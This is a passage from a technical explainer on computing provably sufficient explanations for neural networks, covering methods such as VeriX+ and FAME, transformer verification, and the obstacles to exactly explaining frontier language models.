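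A variant uses QuickXplain, which Ulrich Junker published in 2004. If the first half of the pixels can't vary without changing the prediction, QuickXplain tries the second half before splitting either one. For 784 pixels it needs between 10 and 1,566 queries. It tends to find slightly shorter explanations but take longer. VeriX+ also saves time within each query by testing the most likely rival class first, because if the prediction can change to that class, the others don't need to be tested.

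On a convolutional traffic-sign network with ε at 1%, a VeriX explanation contained 569 pixels and took 1,898 seconds to compute on average. The new order and the group tests reduced these averages to 356 pixels and 251 seconds. QuickXplain shortened the explanations by only another half a pixel and took 330 seconds. On a convolutional MNIST network, the time fell from 439 seconds to 42, but the length fell only from 106 pixels to 101. Wu and colleagues suspect that the earlier MNIST explanations were already close to the smallest possible, but this is difficult to check because finding the smallest explanation is a harder problem.

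### Explaining a smaller network instead

Another way to save time is to make each query easier by shrinking the network. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* merges units that behave similarly over the allowed inputs and widens the ranges to cover the resulting error. The smaller network outputs a range that always contains the original network's output, so any set that is sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original. However, a set that is sufficient for the original may not be sufficient for the smaller network.

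In the toy network, merging all three hidden units widens the ranges. With features 2 and 3 fixed, class 1 scores between 12 and 28 and class 2 between 31 and 59, so the two features are still provably sufficient. With only feature 3 fixed, the ranges are 4 to 28 and 17 to 59. Because they overlap, these ranges don't prove that feature 3 is enough. The method then refines the network by separating one of the merged units again. The ranges become 8 to 22 and 37 to 55, which proves that feature 3 is sufficient by itself.

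The full algorithm does this for one feature after another, using the smallest network that gives an answer. If the small network produces a counterexample, the algorithm runs the original network on it. If the original network's decision also changes, the feature must stay in the explanation. The final explanation is the same one the deletion algorithm would have found on the original network.

Bassan and colleagues report that this reduced the average time by 41% on MNIST (from 208 to 122 seconds), 36% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories (from 1,838 to 1,181 seconds), and 56% on traffic signs (from 6.5 to 2.8 hours). When the computation was stopped after 100 seconds on MNIST, the remaining explanation had 204 pixels on average, compared with 409 for the standard algorithm. Anchors, the sampling method, took about a second or less per image in the same experiments,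 but only 25% of its explanations were sufficient on MNIST, 3% on CIFAR-10 and 17% on traffic signs.

Halving the running time makes slightly larger networks feasible, but it doesn't change how running time grows with network size. Each time the deletion algorithm removes a feature from the explanation, later queries also become harder because more features are free to vary.

### Freeing pixels in batches

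FAME (short for "formal abstract minimal explanations") frees many pixels after a single bound computation. Let c be the predicted class and i a rival class. CROWN gives an upper limit on how far the score of i can exceed the score of c, and this limit is a linear function of the input. At the original image it has some value bᵢ, which must be negative for the method to work. Each pixel j can raise the limit by at most some amount cᵢⱼ when it varies within ε. A batch A of pixels can go free if

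> bᵢ + (the sum of cᵢⱼ over all pixels j in A) ≤ 0, for every rival class i.

So each rival class comes with a budget of −bᵢ, and every free pixel uses up part of it. Boumazouza and colleagues give an example with three features and two rival classes:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost for rival class 1 | 2 | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Cost for rival class 2 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 20 |
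| Largest share of a budget | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 | |

FAME begins with feature 3, whose largest share is lowest, and then considers feature 1. Together they use 5 of the first rival's budget of 10 and 11 of the second's budget of 20, so both can be freed. Adding feature 2 would bring the first rival's total to 12, which is over budget, so feature 2 stays fixed for now. Any one or two of these features would fit the budgets, but all three would not. Adding up the amounts the features use, as the certificate does, avoids the mistake of parallel testing.

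The certificate doesn't prove that feature 2 matters, because the computed effect of each feature is only an upper limit. How high these limits are depends on how many pixels may vary when CROWN computes them. FAME therefore starts with images in which at most m pixels change, frees a batch of at most m pixels, recomputes the limits with that batch free, and repeats this, trying different values of m. Finally, it tests the remaining pixels individually.

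This greedy selection doesn't always give the largest possible batch. Finding that batch is a version of the knapsack problem and is NP-hard with more than two classes. But in a single round, the greedy explanations were only six to nine pixels longer on average than those from an exact knapsack solver, and FAME found them about ten times faster.

When FAME stops, bound propagation can't justify freeing any more pixels. An exact verifier might still free some, so the result is sufficient but not necessarily subset-minimal. To guarantee minimality, Boumazouza and colleagues run VeriX+ with Marabou on the remaining pixels.

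### What FAME's measurements show

The comparison used four networks from the VeriX+ study. The limit on how much each pixel can vary, ε, was 5% for MNIST and 1% for traffic signs. Of 100 images per dataset, only those that are not robust were kept, meaning that the network's decision can change if all pixels vary within ε. A robust image has an empty explanation. The table gives average explanation lengths and computation times.

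| Network | VeriX+ alone | FAME | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 280 pixels, 13.9 s | 225 pixels, 8.8 s | 224 pixels, 13.7 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 160 pixels, 56.7 s | 122 pixels, 5.6 s | 114 pixels, 33.8 s |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 pixels, 56.2 s | 333 pixels, 5.3 s | 333 pixels, 9.3 s |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 pixels, 185.0 s | 322 pixels, 7.4 s | 322 pixels, 138.1 s |

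FAME alone was 25 times as fast as VeriX+ on the convolutional traffic-sign network, and its explanations were shorter, but it does not prove that they are minimal. With that proof included, FAME took 138 seconds, compared with 185 for VeriX+, and it was barely faster than VeriX+ on the fully connected MNIST network.

On the fully connected traffic-sign network, the explanations became longer, even after the exact run. Both sets of explanations are minimal, but minimal explanations can differ in length, as {a, b} and {c} do in the alarm example, and the pixels FAME freed led to a longer one. A single round of FAME gave explanations of only 243 pixels on this network, which is puzzling because further rounds should free more pixels, not fewer. Boumazouza and colleagues don't explain this. In their abstract, they report consistent gains in both size and running time, which the longer explanations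 on this network contradict.

Explanation lengths are also hard to compare across papers. Wu and colleagues reported an average of 180 pixels for VeriX+ on a fully connected MNIST network, also with ε at 5%. The FAME comparison appears to use the same network, since both papers give its accuracy as 93.76%, but there VeriX+ needed 280 pixels. FAME's best figure, 224, is also higher than the 180 reported earlier. The averages may cover different images, so only lengths from the same table can be compared safely.

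Leaving out robust images can also affect these averages. Wu and colleagues found that only 4% of correctly classified digits were robust for the ordinary MNIST network, so leaving them out has little effect there. After adversarial training, which uses deliberately misleading images to make a network more stable, 52.3% were robust, so an average over the rest covers fewer than half of the correctly classified digits.

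All four networks are tiny. Based on the layer sizes in the FAME paper, the fully connected MNIST network has 20 hidden units and about 8,000 parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The largest of the four has about 31,000. The traffic-sign networks distinguish only the ten most frequent of 43 types of sign, with accuracies of 86% and 90%.

Boumazouza and colleagues also tried a larger network, ResNet-2B, which has roughly 110,000 parameters, includes connections that skip over layers, and classifies CIFAR-10 images. They set ε at 2/255, counted each of the 1,024 pixels as one feature, and used a powerful data-centre GPU. VeriX+ ran out of time or memory on every attempt. A single round of FAME freed between five and six pixels on average because the bounds were too loose. Repeated rounds freed 476, leaving 548 in the explanation, and took 32 minutes per image.

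However, they report that the complete procedure frees 241 pixels on average, which would leave 783 fixed. The extra step in that procedure can only free more pixels, so the two figures can't both describe the same images under the same conditions. By either figure, more than half of the image has to stay fixed, and nobody knows how much of that is due to loose bounds.

They describe these as the first formal explanations for such a complex architecture. That may be right for networks with skip connections, but VeriX had already used bound propagation to explain a traffic-sign network with 106,416 ReLU units, compared with about 6,000 in ResNet-2B.

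### What verifiers can handle

Wu and colleagues expect the reach of exact explanations to grow as verifiers improve. Developers compare their verifiers in an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams entered, one of which withdrew, and that there were 25 sets of test problems. The winner was α,β-CROWN, which combines bound propagation on GPUs with a search that splits hard problems into easier ones.

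The smallest test networks include the ACAS Xu networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft, which have 300 hidden units and about 13,000 parameters. Another test set uses VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014 with about 138 million parameters, over a thousand times as many as ResNet-2B. But a network's inclusion in the competition doesn't show that verifiers can settle most questions about it. Whether they can depends largely on how many inputs may vary and by how much. A proof that covers a handful of changing pixels is little evidence that a verifier can handle the late stages of the deletion algorithm, when hundreds of pixels are free.

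The competition's time limits also suit single queries rather than explanations. The limits for all the problems in a test set can total at most six hours, which allows 100 problems of 3.6 minutes each. At 3.6 minutes per query, explaining one MNIST digit with 784 queries could take 47 hours. Group tests and batches reduce the number of queries, but a network that barely fits within the limits for one query may still be too large to explain.

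The scoring rules also affect how far one can trust a verifier. A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150, but the organisers usually don't know the right answers in advance. If two verifiers disagree, the one that claims a counterexample has to produce it. A false proof therefore loses points only if another verifier finds a valid counterexample.

### Models for which exact explanations are cheap

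For some kinds of model, the same explanations take very little computation. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* lists methods for decision trees, linear models and monotonic classifiers, among others.

A decision tree classifies an input by testing its features one after another, and each path through the tests ends in a decision. A set of features is sufficient if no path to a different decision is compatible with their fixed values, which a program can check by going through every such path. This takes time proportional to the size of the tree, so the deletion algorithm is fast. The advantage disappears when a model combines the votes of many trees, as random forests do. Boumazouza and colleagues count random forests among the models that are hard to explain.

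For a linear model, even a smallest explanation is easy to find. Suppose such a model accepts a loan applicant with 10 points to spare, and four features could lower the score by at most 2, 3, 4 and 9 points. The first three could lower it by only 9 points together, so they can all be freed, and the fourth is a sufficient reason by itself. Freeing features in order, starting with the one that could lower the score least, always gives a smallest explanation. If the deletion algorithm started with the fourth feature, it would free it but have to keep the other three. FAME's certificate uses the same arithmetic, but with upper limits instead of exact amounts.

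Neural additive models extend this idea by giving each feature its own small neural network and adding up the outputs. In *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026) first use a verifier to bound how far each feature could push the total towards a different decision. The bounds need only be tight enough to put the features in order, and the small networks can be analysed in parallel. A binary search through the ordered list then finds a smallest explanation. The number of queries about the whole model grows with the logarithm of the number of features, so a thousand features take about ten queries. The researchers report that this is faster than existing algorithms that look only for subset-minimal explanations.

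But an additive model can't represent everything that an ordinary network can, because one feature's contribution can't depend on another feature. For example, "good" is praise and "bad" is criticism, and putting "not" in front reverses both. An additive model adds a number for "not" to a number for the other word, so it can't get all four cases right.

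## What stands in the way of explaining a frontier language model exactly?

A frontier language model is hard to explain exactly because of its size, its use of an operation called attention, the number of prompts it accepts, and the difficulty of defining its decision. Attention is the main way language models account for how "not" changes the meaning of other words, which additive models cannot do, but it also makes language models hard to verify. Better verifiers could help a lot with size and attention, but not much with the other two obstacles.

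### Size

FAME needed half an hour per image for ResNet-2B, which has about 110,000 parameters. Kimi K2, a language model whose weights Moonshot AI published in July 2025, has about a trillion, or nine million times as many. Developers of the leading closed models generally don't publish parameter counts.

Verifiers can answer single queries about networks that are too large for them to explain, but often only when few inputs vary. Two of the largest networks that Kaulen and colleagues list for the 2025 verification competition have 67 and 68 million parameters, but only two and five varying inputs. The competition also includes transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Those that classify photographs have two or three layers and 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. Their designers kept them small because transformers are hard to verify. They also let each colour value change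 by only 1/255 of its range.

Depth is a bigger obstacle than size, which is probably not decisive. Bound propagation doesn't search, so its running time grows only moderately with network size, and a company that can train a trillion-parameter model has a lot of computing power. But the ranges that bound propagation computes get wider from layer to layer, and Kimi K2 has 61 layers. In nearly all of these layers, the model also selects 8 of 384 subnetworks, known as experts, for each token. If a free token can change that selection, the verifier has to cover every selection that remains possible.

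### Why attention loosens the bounds

In a transformer, each position in the text has a vector, which every layer updates. An attention head is the part of a layer that moves information between positions. It computes a query, a key and a value from each vector. To update one position, it multiplies that position's query by the key of every position j that it can see, which gives a score sⱼ. The softmax function converts the scores into weights:

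> aⱼ = e^(sⱼ) / (e^(s₁) + … + e^(sₙ))

The weights are positive and add up to 1. The head's output is the average of the values with these weights.

An attention head multiplies numbers that depend on the input by each other, first queries by keys and then attention weights by values, whereas a ReLU network multiplies such numbers only by fixed weights. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) presented the first verifier for transformers. The difficulties it lists include operations that combine several varying quantities and the dependence of positions on one another.

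Products of two variables are hard to bound tightly with linear limits. Suppose x and y both lie between 0 and 1. Their product is never more than x and never more than y, so a verifier can use either as a linear upper limit. But if x = 1 and y = 0, the product is 0 while the limit x is 1. The smaller of x and y would be a better limit, but it isn't linear, and keeping both options for every product would make the number of cases grow exponentially. Shi and colleagues always use the same one of the two. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) uses a mixture, (1 − α)x + αy, which is a valid limit for any α between 0 and 1, and adjusts α for each product to tighten the final bounds.

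Multiplying attention weights by values causes another kind of error. Suppose that, as one word varies, its attention weight rises steadily from 0.2 to 0.6 while its value falls steadily from 10 to 2, and that all other words have the value 0. The head's output never exceeds 2.45. A verifier that bounds the weight and the value separately has to use 0.6 × 10 = 6 as its upper bound, although no input produces both the highest weight and the highest value. Ataei (2026) proves in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* that methods which know only the range of each score and each value can't avoid this kind of error.

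Transformers also use layer normalisation, which rescales each vector according to how spread out its entries are. If the whole vector may move only a certain distance, its entries can't all change by that distance. A verifier that treats the entries one at a time ignores this limit. For GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model whose vectors have 768 entries, Ataei calculates that such a verifier overestimates the quadratic part of the change in spread by a factor of 767. Some verification experiments avoid the problem by altering the network. Liu and colleagues use a normalisation that leaves out the spread, and the competition's image transformers use batch normalisation, which rescales by fixed numbers after training.

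Researchers disagree about which part of attention makes transformers harder to verify than simpler networks. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) names the softmax, but also shows that the softmax is easy to handle by itself. If the values are fixed and each score varies independently within a known range, the worst case occurs with every score at one end of its range. For n positions, sorting by value reduces the number of combinations to check from 2ⁿ to n + 1.

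Ataei attributes the difficulty to the product of query and key. If both vary within boxes, finding the worst case is NP-hard even with only two tokens. If the query is fixed, or if each position has an explicit list of possible tokens, the exact worst case for one head is easy to compute. These theorems support Ataei's diagnosis, although tighter softmax bounds also help in practice. La Malfa and colleagues enclosed the possible words in a box because verifiers handle boxes well, which was sensible for their simpler networks. For an attention head, however, replacing the list of possible words with a box makes the exact worst case hard to compute.

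With a fixed query and 100,000 possible tokens at each of 999 other positions, computing about 10⁸ scores is enough to find an attention head's worst case over all 10⁴⁹⁹⁵ prompts. But this works only for a head that takes the tokens directly as input. From the second layer on, the vector at each position also depends on other tokens, so the positions no longer vary independently.

### What has been proved about small transformers

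Liu and colleagues tested transformers with one to six layers and TinyBERT, a four-layer model, on classifying reviews as positive or negative. In each of 1,400 tests, they let one word's embedding vary within a radius, kept all other words fixed, and looked for the largest radius at which they could prove that the decision stays the same. This radius was up to 3.6 times as large as with the method of Shi and colleagues on six-layer networks, and up to about 2.7 times as large on TinyBERT. With one layer there was little difference.

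These ratios are best cases, and even a much larger radius may contain no other word's embedding. The tests also let only one word vary, while checking a short sufficient reason for a long review would require letting nearly all the words vary.

Tests on images let every pixel vary at once, but only slightly. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi divided images of handwritten digits into 16 patches, which serve as the tokens of a small attention model. They measured how often they could prove that a correct decision stays the same when every pixel changes by up to ε, first with CROWN alone and then with CROWN plus their exact treatment of the softmax.

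| Task | ε | Proved with CROWN | Proved with exact softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling 0 from 1 | 0.02 | 73.8% | 91.6% |
| Telling 0 from 1 | 0.03 | 20.3% | 77.8% |
| Telling 0 from 1 | 0.05 | 0.2% | 26.0% |
| All ten digits | 0.02 | 3.3% | 12.9% |
| All ten digits | 0.03 | 0.1% | 1.2% |

The improvement is large, but the drop from two digits to ten is also large. Proofs also get harder with more tokens. On artificial attention problems with ε at 0.02, the success rate fell from 18.0% with 4 tokens to 0.7% with 16 and to zero with 32 or more. The strongest attacks on the 32-token problems still left the decision unchanged on average, so at least some of these failures probably come from loose bounds.

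Ataei worked with an actual language model, GPT-2 small, but examined its 144 attention heads one at a time. The new bounds on a head's output were typically four to twenty times tighter than those from CROWN. When the query could vary, computing one bound took a median of 22 seconds with five tokens and 382 seconds with thirteen. A bound on one head's output isn't enough to establish what GPT-2 will write, because later layers process that output.

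Another option is to compute exact answers instead of bounds. *Are Transformers More Robust?* (2022) looks for the smallest change that alters a transformer's decision, whereas earlier methods had computed only a lower bound on its size. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi say that exact methods can settle small cases but don't scale to ordinary softmax attention.

### What the worst-case theorems show

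An auditor may want to know whether any prompt would make a model write insecure code. In theoretical computer science, this is the emptiness problem. For a transformer that answers yes or no, the problem is to find out whether the set of texts it accepts is empty. The equivalence problem is to find out whether two such transformers accept the same texts.

Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) prove in *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* that both problems are EXPSPACE-complete for fixed-precision transformers, which store each number in a fixed number of bits. Solving them can take memory that grows exponentially with the size of the transformer and, under standard assumptions, time that grows doubly exponentially. They are this hard because a fairly small transformer can count up to 2^(2^N), which is already about 18 billion billion for N = 6. Such a transformer might reject every text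 except one that is astronomically long.

This result rules out an efficient method that works for every transformer, but it doesn't show that any particular trained model is hard to analyse. The hard cases in the proof are transformers built to count, and nobody knows how closely a trained language model resembles them. The proof also uses a simplified kind of attention, in which each position attends to exactly one other position.

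Above all, it depends on texts of unlimited length. Real models accept text only up to a maximum length, and anyone can check a proposed prompt within that limit by running the model on it. The search for a bad prompt is then no harder than the NP problems that verifiers already face, and they solve many instances of those.

### Too many prompts

An auditor who can run the model on every allowed prompt doesn't need a verifier. Suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and the prompt has 1,000. Changing one token at a time gives 1,000 × 99,999 prompts, or about 10⁸. Letting two given positions hold any tokens gives 100,000 × 100,000 = 10¹⁰ prompts. The table assumes a computing cluster that runs 10,000 prompts a second, which for a model like Kimi K2 would take hundreds of high-end GPUs or more.

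| What may change | Prompts to run | Time |
|---|---|---|
| any one token, the rest fixed | 10⁸ | 3 hours |
| two given positions | 10¹⁰ | 12 days |
| three given positions | 10¹⁵ | 3,200 years |
| 980 given positions | 10⁴⁹⁰⁰ | |

A large developer would have enough compute to check every single-token change. This would identify exactly the necessary tokens, the ones in every sufficient reason. But if the prompt mentions the client's name twice, replacing either mention alone may not change the output, in which case the check would miss the name.

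The deletion algorithm can't get far with exhaustive checks, because by the third freed token the check would take millennia. Exhaustive checks are possible only when very few positions are free, but a sufficient reason of 20 tokens in a 1,000-token input would leave 980 free. Each additional free position multiplies the work by 100,000, so even a computer a million times faster could handle only one more.

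These counts also leave out prompts of other lengths. Adding a sentence near the beginning shifts every later token, so a guarantee about fixed positions doesn't cover the longer prompt. Users and attackers often make such changes.

### What counts as the decision?

In the counts above, the decision is the most probable next token. This is well defined, and sometimes it is all an auditor needs, for example when the next token determines whether an assistant deletes a file or asks for permission first.

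Most unsafe behaviour takes more than one token. To write a 500-token reply, the model runs 500 times, each time with the tokens it has already written added to its input. If a verifier can't rule out that a free part of the prompt changes the first token, it has to follow both possible continuations. With two possible tokens at every step, it would have to cover 2⁵⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁵⁰, replies.

Auditors also have to decide which replies are harmful. There is no formula for this, so they often use a second language model as a judge. The proof is then about the judge's label rather than about harm. If changing a few words of the prompt leads to an equally harmful reply that the judge labels harmless, the changed prompt counts as a counterexample. The sufficient reason then has to include at least one of those words, even though changing them made no difference to the harm.

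Narrower definitions of the decision don't require a judge. The decision could be whether the reply contains a certain command, or whether a program that scans code for security holes reports one. Such tests are precise, but they miss any harm their designers didn't anticipate.

Randomness is another obstacle. Assistants usually pick each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so the same prompt can lead to a harmful reply once and a harmless one the next time. An auditor can fix the random numbers, but the guarantee then holds only for those numbers. The auditor could instead define the decision to be explained as whether the probability of a harmful reply exceeds 1%. Computing that probability exactly would require adding up the probabilities of all harmful replies, and estimating it from samples would reintroduce the uncertainty that the proof was meant to remove.

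Even without deliberate randomness, a model may give different replies to the same prompt, because rounding errors depend on the order in which a computer adds numbers. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ is 0, but (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 is 1. Bergsträßer and colleagues note that the scores in an attention head can depend on this order, and they limit their claims about fixed precision to a single fixed order. A server that handles many requests at once may not always add numbers in the same order. If two tokens are nearly tied, rounding can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the reply may then differ.

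Rounding affects verifiers too. In a trial on artificial attention heads, the solver that Ataei used returned upper limits that were too low in 230 of 60,154 cases. Ataei therefore replaced its answers with slightly higher limits that remain valid despite such errors. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi proved their method correct for exact arithmetic but computed most of their results with rounded numbers.

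The decision is hardest to define for agents, which are assistants that carry out long tasks by running commands and reading the results. Most of an agent's input doesn't exist at the start because it depends on the agent's own actions and on how files, websites and other programs respond, so f would have to include a model of all of these. An auditor can instead record a run and explain a single step, such as the command that deleted a log file. But the recorded input includes what the agent wrote earlier. If it had just written that it would delete the log, that sentence might be a sufficient reason for the command. The explanation would be correct but wouldn't show what led the agent to plan the deletion.

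### Explaining something easier

Explaining the full model exactly is out of reach. One can simplify the network, restrict the inputs, or explain a simpler model instead, but each of these changes what the proof is about.

The weights and unit outputs of a binarised network can each take only two values, so a logic solver can represent the network exactly. Bassan and colleagues point out that finding a smallest explanation remains hard even for these networks. A proof about a binarised copy of a language model also applies only to the copy, because the original may give different outputs.

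Quantisation is a milder simplification that stores the weights with fewer bits, for example four instead of sixteen. Many operators run their models in this form, so a proof about the quantised network applies to the model they use. But quantisation doesn't reduce the number of possible prompts, and attention still multiplies queries by keys. The hardness proof of Bergsträßer and colleagues holds even when all the numbers are fixed-precision integers.

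Restricting the inputs can help much more. Suppose an auditor divides the 1,000-token prompt into 20 parts, such as the client's name, each instruction and each attached file, and writes one neutral replacement for each part. Keeping or replacing each part gives 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 prompts, which the cluster above could run in under two minutes. The results form a complete table, like the one for the alarm. A simple program can use it to find every exact sufficient reason for the actual model's next token over these prompts, without a verifier.

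The proof would then cover only those million prompts. If the client's name is sufficient, the model makes the same choice whichever of the other 19 parts the auditor replaces, but a different replacement for any of them could still change the choice. How useful the result is depends on whether the auditor chose replacements that test the suspicion, which a proof can't show.

The remaining option is to explain a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the original. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* (Jiang, Hague et al., 2026) uses programs in C-RASP, a small language for tasks that transformers can learn. A C-RASP program counts how often certain conditions have held so far and compares the counts. A program that recognises correctly nested brackets, for instance, counts opening and closing brackets and accepts the text if the closing ones never outnumber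 the opening ones and the totals are equal at the end.

Jiang and colleagues find C-RASP programs by searching for one that fits a set of positive and negative examples. They then translate the program into a language for embedded systems, for which good verifiers already exist. Finding and verifying a program together took at most 300 seconds per test problem, but these problems were simple formal languages. C-RASP cannot express some simple tasks, such as determining whether a text contains an even number of a's. No method can verify every C-RASP program, because even whether a program accepts any text at all is undecidable.

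A proof about the program applies to the language model only if the two agree on every allowed input. Matching a set of examples doesn't establish that. If they agree on 99.9% of test prompts, a counterexample to the explanation may be among the remaining 0.1%. Proving full agreement would require solving a kind of equivalence problem that Bergsträßer and colleagues show is intractable in general. The smaller networks in *Explaining, Fast and Slow* avoid this difficulty because their output ranges always contain the original network's output. Fitting a surrogate program to examples doesn't guarantee that relationship.

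### Will better verifiers be enough?

Optimists can point to rapid progress. The first verifier for transformers appeared in 2020. In 2026, Liu and colleagues more than tripled the provable radius in some cases, and Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi raised one success rate from 20% to 78%. Ataei's bounds have guaranteed accuracy. For small changes to the input, halving the size of the change reduces the possible error to about a quarter. This helps an auditor tell a fragile model from a loose bound, which earlier methods for transformers could not do. Bassan and colleagues also say that the range of what verifiers can handle has recently grown rapidly.

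Liu and colleagues call transformer verification a field at a very early stage, and Bassan and colleagues say that even subset-minimal explanations remain limited to relatively small models. The recent gains also concern small changes to the input, while a sufficient reason for a prompt has to guarantee the same output even when the tokens outside it are replaced with completely different words.

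Theory suggests that an attention head's output is hard to bound accurately when its inputs change a lot. Ataei considers heads with two tokens that vary within boxes and a score that can move by between 1.12 and 2. Unless P = NP, no fast method can bound the output of every such head to within 0.5% of its range. A rise of 1.12 in one score roughly triples that token's weight relative to the others, and replacing a word with an unrelated one could easily change a score that much. The theorem concerns the worst heads, and trained ones may be easier to bound. However, Ataei proves good accuracy only for small changes, and that result doesn't extend to changes of this size.

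The sceptics have the stronger case about short sufficient reasons over ordinary prompts. Progress so far makes it more plausible that verifiers will one day cover a few free words in a moderately large transformer. Bassan and colleagues suggest designing models that are easier to explain instead of relying only on better verifiers, and they present their work on additive models as a first step. They say the main challenge is keeping such models accurate and expressive. For language, the models would have to capture the effect of "not".

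## Are the explanations short enough to use, and what is lost by weakening the guarantee?

Even if better verifiers could produce a sufficient reason for a long prompt, an auditor would still have to understand it. Published explanations for much smaller inputs are already long, and shortening them usually weakens the guarantee.

### How much of the input has to stay fixed

The table gives average explanation sizes for the six networks on which Wu and colleagues tested VeriX+. A coloured pixel counts as one feature, and the averages exclude robust images, whose explanations are empty.

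| Network | Free pixels may change by | Pixels in the explanation | Share of the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 5% | 180 of 784 | 23% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 5% | 101 of 784 | 13% |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 1% | 334 of 1,024 | 33% |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 1% | 356 of 1,024 | 35% |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 1% | 466 of 1,024 | 45% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 1% | 554 of 1,024 | 54% |

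If these shares carried over to a 1,000-token prompt, an explanation would contain 130 to 540 tokens. They may not, because neighbouring pixels share more information than neighbouring words do. Each pixel could also change only slightly, whereas an auditor would want to replace words with unrelated ones, which tends to make explanations longer. For the ten-word film review discussed earlier, the smallest explanation was the whole text.

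Pixels are also easier to take in than words. A reader can see at a glance that 180 highlighted pixels cover the middle of a digit, but has to read 180 tokens scattered through a prompt one by one. Wu and colleagues suggest that future work should measure how useful explanations are to people, as well as how large they are.

### What length does to readers

Two experiments by overlapping teams at Harvard and Google Brain measured how people cope with longer explanations. In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) told participants that a program had determined what various aliens like to eat, or which medicines they need. Each participant saw if-then rules, observations about an alien, and a recommendation, and had to say whether the recommendation followed from the rules. Using aliens meant that nobody could answer from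 prior knowledge.

In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) also asked participants to work out a recommendation themselves and to say whether changing one observation would make a recommendation right or wrong. Both teams recruited online workers and excluded those who failed the practice questions.

| | Narayanan and colleagues | Lage and colleagues |
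|---|---|---|
| People recruited for all experiments | 600 | 900 |
| People analysed in the length experiments | 161 | 128 |
| Rules in the explanation | 2, 6 or 10 | 2, 5 or 10 |
| Extra time per rule | 3.3 to 3.8 seconds | 1.0 to 1.2 seconds |
| Reported effect on accuracy | little | not significant |

Longer explanations clearly slowed people down in the earlier experiment. In the later one, the effect was smaller and statistically significant in only one of the two settings.

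Adding rules may have reduced accuracy more than it appears from the results of Narayanan and colleagues. They report coefficients of −0.012 and −0.017 per rule and describe them as coming from a logistic regression, which would make the effect negligible. But with so few participants, logistic coefficients that small couldn't be as statistically significant as the paper reports. If they are instead changes in the share of correct answers, accuracy fell by about 9 to 14 percentage points between two rules and ten.

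Lage and colleagues found no such decline, but they had told participants to put accuracy before speed. They think participants therefore spent more time on any harder explanations instead of making more mistakes. In their pilot studies, time pressure made participants much less accurate, which matters for an auditor who has hundreds of explanations to read before a release.

Questions about changes were the hardest. In the length experiments, participants took 14 to 21 seconds longer to answer them than to work out a recommendation, and they got more of them wrong. Auditors often ask this kind of question because they want to know what would have made the model behave differently.

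Shortening an explanation by naming groups of conditions does not necessarily help either. In a separate experiment, each additional concept slowed participants by about six seconds, and they were slower when a concept had a name and a definition than when the rules spelled it out each time. An audit tool that replaced forty tokens with the label "billing details" might therefore save less reading time than its designers expect.

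These results transfer only partly to expert auditors. Auditors have training, software and more than a minute per question, so the participants' response times probably overstate the difficulty auditors would have. However, the experiments stopped at ten rules, and participants only had to apply rules that contained everything they needed. A program can check whether a prompt contains the listed tokens, but the auditor must judge whether it is suspicious that these tokens settle the decision, and neither experiment tested that kind of judgment. Lage and colleagues leave for future work how their results relate to finding errors and deciding whether to trust a model. The experiments are a reason to prefer short explanations, but they don't establish the length at which an explanation stops being useful to an auditor.

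### Why stronger guarantees need longer explanations

A toy network from Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, is small enough to show by hand why explanations grow when more inputs are allowed. It has three inputs between 0 and 4, two hidden ReLU units and two classes. Within this range, its calculations reduce to one rule:

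> The network returns class 1 if 6x₁ + 5x₃ ≥ 4x₂, and class 2 otherwise.

The input (1, 1, 3) belongs to class 1, because 21 is more than 4. Suppose each free feature may move up or down by some amount within the range from 0 to 4. In the worst case, x₁ and x₃ are as low as possible and x₂ is as high as possible.

| Free features may move by | Worst case if all are free | Sufficient reasons |
|---|---|---|
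| 1 | 10 ≥ 8, still class 1 | the empty set |
| 2 | 5 < 12, class 2 | {2} and {3} |
| 3, which covers the whole range | 0 < 16, class 2 | {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3} |

If the other features can move by at most 2, fixing x₃ at 3 is enough, because it raises the left side to 15 and the right side can't exceed 12. If they can move over their whole range, the right side can reach 16, so fixing x₃ alone just fails and a second feature has to stay fixed.

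The length of an explanation also depends on how easily the model's decision changes. On the fully connected MNIST network, Wu and colleagues found that adversarial training shortened the explanations of correct decisions from 177 to 128 pixels, while accuracy fell from 93.8% to 92.9%. But adversarial training produces a different model, and auditors usually have to examine the one the developer intends to release.

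### Settling for a high probability

In the toy example, x₃ alone is not a sufficient reason over the whole range because it fails in a small corner where x₁ is almost 0 and x₂ is almost 4. If all values of x₁ and x₂ are equally likely, the chance that they fall in that corner is 1 in 768. One could report x₃ alone and accept that chance of failure.

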